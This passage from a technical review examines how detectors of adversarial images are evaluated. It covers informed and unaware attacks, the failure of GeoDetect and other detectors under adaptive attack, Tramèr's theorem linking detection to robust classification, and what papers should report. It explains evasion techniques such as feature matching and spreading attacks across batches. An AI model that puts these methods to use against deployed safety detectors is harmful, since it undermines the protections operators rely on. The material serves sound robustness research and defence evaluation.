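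The attack succeeded 98% of the time both with and without the detector. The detector increased the average change by only 4%, from 5.1 to 5.3. Both figures are more than twice the 2.26 that a fully informed attacker needed, but most of that increase comes from the attacker not having the target network, which also makes an unprotected classifier harder to attack. A person would probably notice a change of 5.3 on MNIST, since people could begin to notice changes at 3.81.

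Three other MNIST experiments gave similar results:

- For the detector that examines hidden activity, the attacker had the real classifier and a substitute detector trained on the other half of the data. Low-confidence attacks transferred 84% of the time. High-confidence attacks transferred 98% of the time but needed 28% more change.
- For kernel density, the attacker had only 5% of the training images, none of which the real detector used. The attack still worked, with no more change than under full knowledge.
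- For dropout, attacks transferred 90% of the time. Raising this to 98% increased the average change by 15%, to 4.23. Missing the exact parameters cost little here because the full-knowledge attack already has to work for many random versions of the network.

These results count against the doubts that Miller and colleagues raised about substitute detectors, which were that a substitute may not closely mirror the real detector's decisions. That may be true, but the attacker needs the two detectors to agree only on the images the attacker submits, and a safety margin makes that more likely.

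However, the transfer rates all come from MNIST, and the attacker always knew the type of detector and how to train it. The rates don't show that an attack on a substitute of one type would pass a detector of another, which is what an attacker who only suspects that a detector exists would need. Miller and colleagues' argument is better supported for that attacker.

### Recent detectors under informed attack

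Hasanebrahimi and colleagues tested GeoDetect, their detector for vision-language models, against an attacker who knew everything except which clean images the detector would use for comparison, and who used a separate set instead. The attacker's objective was the usual attack loss minus 0.1 times the detector's score, so raising the objective also lowers the score. The table shows the detector's AUROC on the task of matching Flickr30k photographs to captions. The two CLIP models differ in the network that processes the image.

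| Model and attacked embedding | k-NN distance: unaware | k-NN distance: informed | LID: unaware | LID: informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ResNet-50), image | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| CLIP (vision transformer), image | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.32 |
| ALBEF, image | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| ALBEF, fused | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| TCL, image | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| TCL, fused | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.92 |

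The Flickr30k results don't support Hasanebrahimi and colleagues' conclusion that GeoDetect remains robust. Near-perfect k-NN detection on ALBEF fell to guessing, and the LID score of 0.32 is worse than guessing. The detector kept some value on COCO, another set of captioned photographs, where AUROCs against informed attackers were 0.68 to 0.74 for the k-NN distance and 0.84 to 0.95 for LID.

In three cases the informed attacker did worse than the unaware one. LID became better at recognizing attacks on the fused embeddings of ALBEF and TCL, and the k-NN distance for TCL's fused embedding rose from 0.33 to 0.51. Extra knowledge can't make an attacker weaker, so something else must explain this. Some of the increase may come from the detector's settings, which differed between the tests. On ALBEF and TCL, the unaware test used comparison sets of 64 images and 40 neighbours for LID, while the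 informed test used 32 images and 20 neighbours.

The rest may come from an attack poorly matched to the detector. The detector combines LID values from several layers using a trained classifier, but the attack's formula includes only the LID of an embedding. Lowering that one value may not lower the combined score. The attack also used the same weight of 0.1 for every model, whereas Metzen and colleagues tried eleven balances between the two goals and found that only some defeated their detector.

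*USAD* reports that its combined batch test remains robust against an adaptive attack. But an attacker who knows about a batch test can send altered images less often, so that each batch is mostly clean, which is simpler than designing a new objective.

GraphRectify reports scores only for attackers who know about the detector, so we can't tell from them how much that knowledge helped. *Learning to Verify* has the same limitation, but it clearly shows why training against informed attackers matters.

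An attacker has to make a second network favour the same wrong class as the base classifier to get past the verifier. On CIFAR-10, 57% of successful PGD examples passed the verifier. Four simpler detectors each accepted at least 98% of examples when the same kind of attack targeted them.

Those four detectors all had AUROCs of about 0.03 or lower, so they scored almost every altered image as more normal than almost every clean one. An operator might respond by also flagging images with unusually normal scores, but an attacker who learned of this could aim for an average score instead.

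The verifier's advantage comes mainly from its training, which uses attacks designed to fool both it and the classifier. When it was trained without them, the share of successful attacks that got past it rose from 54% to nearly 100%. The patterns of network activity that guide the training attacks did not improve detection. Without these patterns, the share of PGD examples that got past the verifier fell from 57% to 51%, although it became less accurate on clean images.

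The detector did much worse against a Carlini–Wagner attack with an L2 limit of 3.0, accepting 96% of successful examples on CIFAR-10. It had trained only on L∞ attacks, which may explain this, but the two limits also allow different amounts of change. If every colour value in a 32 × 32 image moves by the full 8/255, the image changes by 1.74 in the L2 norm, and the Carlini–Wagner limit was 72% higher than that. On STL-10, whose original photographs are 96 × 96 pixels, the L∞ limit allows the larger L2 change.

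| Dataset | Largest L2 change allowed by the L∞ limit | PGD examples that passed | Carlini–Wagner examples that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.74 | 57% | 96% |
| SVHN | 1.74 | 57% | 95% |
| STL-10 | 5.2 at original size | 51% | 38% |

The Carlini–Wagner attack did better than PGD on the two datasets where it was allowed larger perturbations, and worse on the one where its limit was probably smaller. Perturbation size may therefore explain much of the difference. Comparing the attacks at equal L2 lengths would show how much of the difference comes from training on a single norm.

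### When a failed attack means little

An informed attack that succeeds gives the tester an image that beats the detector. If the attack fails, the tester can't tell whether no such image exists within the budget or the search missed it.

Carlini and Wagner nearly made this mistake with dropout. They first built an extra class from the spread of the randomized outputs, much as they had for the other detectors, and the defence still caught 60% of the attacks. The problem was that the spread in their objective depends on probabilities instead of logits, so no single value of c worked well throughout the search.

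They then removed the spread from the objective. The detector accepts an image when the randomized networks agree, so they fixed several random dropout patterns and searched for an image that all the resulting networks assigned to the target class. The new objective was the sum of those networks' ordinary logit losses. This attack succeeded 98% of the time against the same detector.

A search can also fail because the detector provides no useful gradient. In the two-input example, suppose the penalty is 1 when the detector flags the input and 0 otherwise. Its gradient is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it doesn't exist. The attack would end at (0.4, −0.3), as it would if the attacker didn't know about the detector, and the detector would flag it. RAID's random forest has a similar problem, because its output changes in jumps. An attacker can replace such a detector with a smooth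 approximation during the search, or use a method that doesn't need gradients.

Training a detector against an attack can produce a milder version of this problem. Metzen and colleagues suggest two reasons why their improved detector was harder to fool: fewer images may fool both the classifier and the detector, or the remaining ones may lie in irregular places where gradient-based attacks have trouble finding them. Only the first would protect against an attacker with a better search method.

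In *Learning to Verify*, three detector-aware L∞ attacks got between 57.1% and 57.5% of their successful CIFAR-10 examples past the verifier. The similar results make it less likely that one of the attacks was badly tuned. But all three use gradients and take 80 detector-aware steps, so they could share a weakness.

Testers can catch many failed searches by checking for results that should be impossible. An informed attack should never do worse than an unaware one against the same detector with the same budget. Raising the budget should never reduce the joint evasion rate either, because the attacker doesn't have to use all of it. If either result appears, the tester can start the search from the unaware attack's result, try more values for the detector's weight, or alternate between attacking the classifier and attacking the detector.

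If there is no limit on how much the attacker can change an image, the attack should almost always succeed. The attacker can replace a photograph of a cat with an ordinary photograph of a dog. The classifier will probably label it "dog", and a detector with a 5% false positive rate will accept about 95% of such photographs. If one fails, the attacker can try another. If a detector still stops half of the attacks under these conditions, the attack's search method is poor.

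## What follows from a high or a low detection rate

A low detection rate means that many attacks made without any knowledge of the detector get past it. An attacker who knows the detector can submit the same images, so the detector is weak against both kinds of attacker. A high rate is evidence only that the detector catches attacks like those in the test, because an attacker who knows the detector can try something else.

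### What carries over to a better informed attacker

For any set of attacks, let E be the highest joint evasion rate that an attack in the set achieves. The attacks in a test are some of those open to an unaware attacker. An informed attacker can use all of the unaware attacker's methods, as well as others that rely on the detector's parameters. Adding attacks to a set can't lower its maximum, so

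E(tested) ≤ E(unaware) ≤ E(informed)

A detector's lowest detection rate against attackers who know about it is no higher than its lowest rate against attackers who don't, which is no higher than the lowest rate in the test. Suppose three attacks always fool the classifier, and a detector catches 95%, 90% and 60% of their images. An attacker who knows about the detector can then get past it at least 40% of the time. The 95% and 90% results don't rule out that this attacker could succeed every time.

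Comparing an unaware attacker with an informed one is valid only if both face the same classifier and detector, with the same budget, threshold and success criterion. An unaware attacker with a large budget may do better than an informed one with a small budget. A detector may miss more unaware attacks at a 1% false positive rate than informed attacks at 5%. An informed attacker who needs a particular wrong class may fail where an unaware attacker who accepts any wrong class succeeds. Both attackers also need the same access to the classifier, because an attacker without its parameters may do worse than one who has them.

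A low detection rate is evidence only against the detector tested. For instance, Carlini and Wagner had trouble training their copy of the detector by Metzen and colleagues, so a better-trained copy might detect more adversarial examples.

### Four conclusions from one high rate

Suppose a detector flags 95% of the successful adversarial examples from one attack designed without knowledge of the detector, at a false positive rate of 1%. Researchers might draw any of four conclusions from this result, each needing different evidence.

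A high detection rate is nearly enough by itself to establish that the detector catches these attacks. Readers also need to know the attack's settings, its success rate on the unprotected classifier, whether the tester used new images, and how many. If the detector flags 95 of 100 images, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to 98%. If it flags 950 of 1,000, the range narrows to 93% to 96%.

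To support the claim that a detector catches any attack made without knowledge of it, researchers need to test it against many attacks. These should include small and large changes, low and high confidence, several norms, and methods that the detector's designers did not use in training. The researchers should report the worst result as well as the average.

Even then, the claim is too strong if taken literally, because someone who knows nothing about the detector could, by luck, choose the same image that an informed attacker would compute. A detector that caught every unaware attack would therefore have to withstand informed attacks too. The claim makes more sense if it covers only the attacks that people are likely to use, such as those in standard toolkits. Researchers then need evidence about what attackers do, and they need to update the test when the tools change.

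Showing that a detector is robust requires either testing it against a strong attack that takes the detector into account or proving its robustness mathematically. An attacker with full knowledge defeated all ten methods that Carlini and Wagner tested, including those that had done well against an attacker unaware of the detector.

An attacker can evade some detectors by picking a clean image from another class and altering the original image until its features at an inner layer of the classifier match those of the clean image. A detector that reads only that layer must give both images the same score, so if it accepts the clean image, it also accepts the altered one. Tramèr and colleagues found this method effective against many detectors.

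They also found that successful attacks were consistently simpler than the adaptive attacks in the papers they re-examined. In some of those papers, the loss function tracked attack success so poorly that even finding its optimum might not have fooled the system. Researchers should check that a better loss value means a better attack before they treat a failed attack as evidence of robustness.

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) argued in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* that adversarial examples must differ statistically from legitimate data "by definition", because the classifier would label adversarial images of cats correctly if they followed the pattern it had learned for cats.

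But the same reasoning applies to an ordinary photograph that the classifier gets wrong, so it doesn't identify a sign of tampering. It also compares altered cats with clean cats, while a detector isn't given the true labels. Suppose a classifier uses a single number, which is near 2 for cats and near 8 for dogs, and an attack moves every cat to near 8 and every dog to near 2. The classifier is now always wrong, but if there are as many cats as dogs, the overall distribution of numbers is about the same as before, so a detector that used only those numbers couldn't detect the attack.

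A single counterexample shows that a property isn't intrinsic to adversarial examples. Low kernel density, for instance, isn't intrinsic, because Carlini and Wagner made adversarial examples with ordinary densities. They concluded in 2017 that there were "no known intrinsic properties" separating adversarial examples from normal images, though one may still exist. To establish one, researchers would have to show that it remains after deliberate attempts to remove it, on several datasets and classifiers, and preferably explain why any small change that causes an error must also produce it.

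### Why the better score can belong to the weaker detector

A detector that catches more unaware attacks can be easier for an informed attacker to evade. In Carlini and Wagner's MNIST tests, Grosse and colleagues' detector, which adds a class for adversarial examples to the classifier, caught 98.5% of unaware attacks, and the dropout detector caught 75%. But an informed attacker needed only about 10% more distortion to evade Grosse and colleagues' detector, and about 80% more to evade the dropout detector.

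Neither detection figure comes with a false positive rate, so a lower threshold might have raised the 75%, but the difference in distortion is still large. The reversal occurs because the detection rate depends on whether the detector flags the image at which the unaware attack stops, while the difficulty of evasion depends on how much farther the attacker must go to reach an image that the detector accepts.

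Suppose detector A flags every adversarial image whose change is up to 10% larger than the smallest change that fools the classifier. Detector B flags changes up to 80% larger, but works on only three images in four. If the unaware attack stops at the decision boundary, A catches all of its images and B catches 75%. But an informed attacker needs 10% more change to evade A and, on average, 60% more to evade B. An unaware attacker who raised the confidence margin might also exceed A's 10% range, so testing several margins could reveal A's weakness without a detector-aware attack.

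Hasanebrahimi and colleagues' Flickr30k results show a similar reversal for attacks on the image embedding. The k-NN distance beat LID on all four models when the attacker didn't know about the detector, but LID did better on three of the four when the attacker did. This may be partly because the attack was less suited to evading LID.

An operator who expects only ready-made attacks could reasonably prefer the extra class. One who expects attackers to study the detector should prefer dropout, even though it misses more attacks in the ordinary test.

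### Robust detection implies robust classification

Researchers turned to detection because it seemed easier than labelling adversarial examples correctly. Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that the difference is smaller than it seems if the detector must withstand every attack within a perturbation budget.

He treats the classifier and detector as one system that either labels or rejects each input. The system is robust on an image x at distance ε if it labels x correctly, and either rejects or correctly labels every image within ε of x. He proves that anyone with such a system can build a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance ε/2 on at least as many images. The new classifier is also at least as accurate on clean images.

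Given an input x̂, which may be an altered copy of x, the new classifier works as follows:

1. It runs the original system on x̂ and returns the label if there is one.
2. If the system rejects x̂, it searches for an image within ε/2 of x̂ that the system accepts, and returns that image's label.
3. If it finds no such image, it guesses.

To see why this works, suppose the original system is robust on x at distance ε, and the attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to get x̂. The search in step 2 always succeeds, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the system accepts it. The search may find a different image, x′, but x′ is also within ε/2 of x̂, so it is within ε of x. Any label the system gives x′ must therefore be correct.

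Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes. If a sender transmits either 000 or 111, the receiver can detect up to two wrong digits, because two errors can't turn one valid message into the other. The receiver can correct an error by choosing the nearer valid message, but this works for only one wrong digit, so correction covers half the distance that detection does.

The new classifier is too slow to use. With ε = 8/255, step 2 covers changes to each colour value of up to four brightness levels in either direction. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so there are up to 9³⁰⁷², or about 10²⁹³¹, images to consider. When the detector is a neural network, no known efficient method is guaranteed to find an image it accepts.

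The construction needs no extra training data, though, and Tramèr points to evidence that a lack of data limits robust classification more than a lack of computing power does. For example, training on attacked images can make a classifier resist attacks on every CIFAR-10 training image, but it still fails on many new ones. He therefore thinks a slow classifier far more robust than any existing one would be a surprising breakthrough, but concedes that nobody knows whether unlimited computation could help.

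Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 gives a detector that is robust at ε, by rejecting any input that has a differently labelled image within ε/2 of it. This detector is slow, and it may reject more clean images. *Two Heads are Actually Better than One* (2023) adapts the construction to models that adjust themselves to the test inputs. It uses ε/3 instead of ε/2, because the guarantee for those models doesn't cover all the points that the ε/2 version needs.

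### Checking a claim of robustness

The theorem provides a quick check. A reader can take a detector's claimed robustness at ε and compare it with the best known classifier at ε/2. If a paper gives only separate error rates, Tramèr uses

share of images handled robustly ≥ 1 − (FPR + share of attacks missed + classifier's error rate on clean images)

He applied this to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the claimed results implied a classifier far better than any that existed at the time. For example, the claimed result for one CIFAR-10 detector was 75% at an L2 distance of 2.9, which implied a classifier with 75% accuracy under attack at 1.45, when the best existing classifier reached 30%.

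The check can also reveal that an adaptive attack was weak. Another of the 14 detectors missed at most 5% of adaptive attacks with an L2 budget of 8.9 on MNIST. That budget is larger than the average distance from an MNIST digit to the nearest digit of another class. An attacker could often have stayed within it by replacing a 3 with a genuine 8, which the detector is not designed to reject.

Passing the check doesn't show that a detector is robust. One of the two detectors that passed, by Roth and colleagues, had already been broken by Tramèr and colleagues in 2020. *Learning to Verify* also passes. Its CIFAR-10 error rates under informed PGD attacks imply a robust accuracy of at least about 31% at 8/255, and the true figure can't be much higher because more than half of the attacks evaded detection. Tramèr's comparison classifier reached 79% at 4/255, well above that figure.

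Some detectors have a proof covering every attack within the budget. A certified CIFAR-10 detector by Sheikholeslami and colleagues is robust on 37% of images at 8/255, while a certified classifier by Zhang and colleagues reaches 39% at 4/255. These figures closely fit the factor of two, and they are far below the detection rates that researchers usually report against attackers unaware of the detector.

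The theorem doesn't contradict those high rates, because it assumes that the system handles every image within ε of the original, whereas an unaware test tries one or a few. If the detector misses other wrongly labelled images nearby, the search in step 2 may find one of them and return the wrong label. Tramèr applied his check to results from fixed attacks by treating them as worst-case claims. A claim only to have caught 98.5% of the attacks tested doesn't imply a breakthrough in classification, so the check gives no reason to doubt it.

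The check also can't be done with an AUROC alone, which isn't enough to calculate the lower limit. The proof applies only to distances that obey the triangle inequality, and the usual measure of an adversarial patch (a block of altered pixels, such as a sticker on a road sign) doesn't obey it.

### What an imperfect detector is worth

Carlini and Wagner ask researchers to show that an attacker who knows the defence cannot evade it. Miller and colleagues reply that classifiers built to resist attack would also fail this test, since an attacker with full knowledge of such a classifier can nearly always find a change that fools it. The only protection left would then be a person who happened to notice the change.

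They also argue that detection is useful in ways that correct classification is not. When an attacker submits an image they created, classifying it correctly helps no honest user, but flagging it lets the operator block the attacker. Similarly, a self-driving car that detects an attack can pull over and wait for instructions. This is a good answer to the claim that Tramèr's theorem makes detection pointless, because the theorem compares how hard the two tasks are, not how useful they are.

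The narrower claim is that a detector makes attacks harder. Metzen and colleagues observe that the inputs that fool both the classifier and the detector are a subset of those that fool the classifier, so adding a separate detector can't reduce the smallest change an attacker needs. The detector may not increase that change by much either, and a weak attack can exaggerate the increase, because any attack finds a change that works, not necessarily the smallest. Grosse and colleagues reported that their scheme increased the necessary change by 150% on one of their three datasets, where it caught few attacks. Carlini and Wagner's better attack needed only 10% more on MNIST, although the two figures may describe different datasets. Grosse and colleagues later added a note conceding that their scheme was vulnerable to optimization-based attacks, though these took more computation.

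Carlini and Wagner also judge defences by degree. They could evade dropout, but they call it the only one of the ten defences that they did not completely break.

Whether making attacks harder deters anyone depends on the system. Suppose one attempt in four gets past the detector, and the attacker can't test images privately. On average, the attacker triggers three flags before succeeding. They could lose three accounts, or nothing if flags have no consequences.

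Miller and colleagues support their case by comparing the attacker's computing time with the defender's. The work a detector adds is the difference between the attacker's work with it and without it, which this comparison doesn't measure. Some of that work is needed only once. Designing an attack on a new detector takes skill, but Tramèr and colleagues released the code for all of their attacks, and anyone can now reuse it.

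For readers to check a claim that a detector raises the attacker's costs, a paper needs to report:

- the joint evasion rates of the best unaware and informed attacks at several budgets, using one threshold set on separate clean images, with its false positive rate;
- the smallest successful change found for each image with and without the detector, and how often the search found none;
- the computing time, queries and flagged attempts per successful image, with and without the detector;
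- the informed attack's loss function and settings, the alternatives that the researchers tried, and the code;
- what happens after a flag, and what the attacker can see of it.

Code matters because it lets others look for an easier attack. The paper should also report how the detector inconveniences honest users, beyond false alarms on clean images. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) points out that studies typically don't penalize a system for rejecting an altered image. A system can then score well by rejecting many slightly altered images that it could have labelled correctly. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues propose a penalty for rejection that is highest for the smallest changes. This makes sense where slight changes are often innocent, as with camera noise, but less so where any sign of tampering should prompt an investigation.
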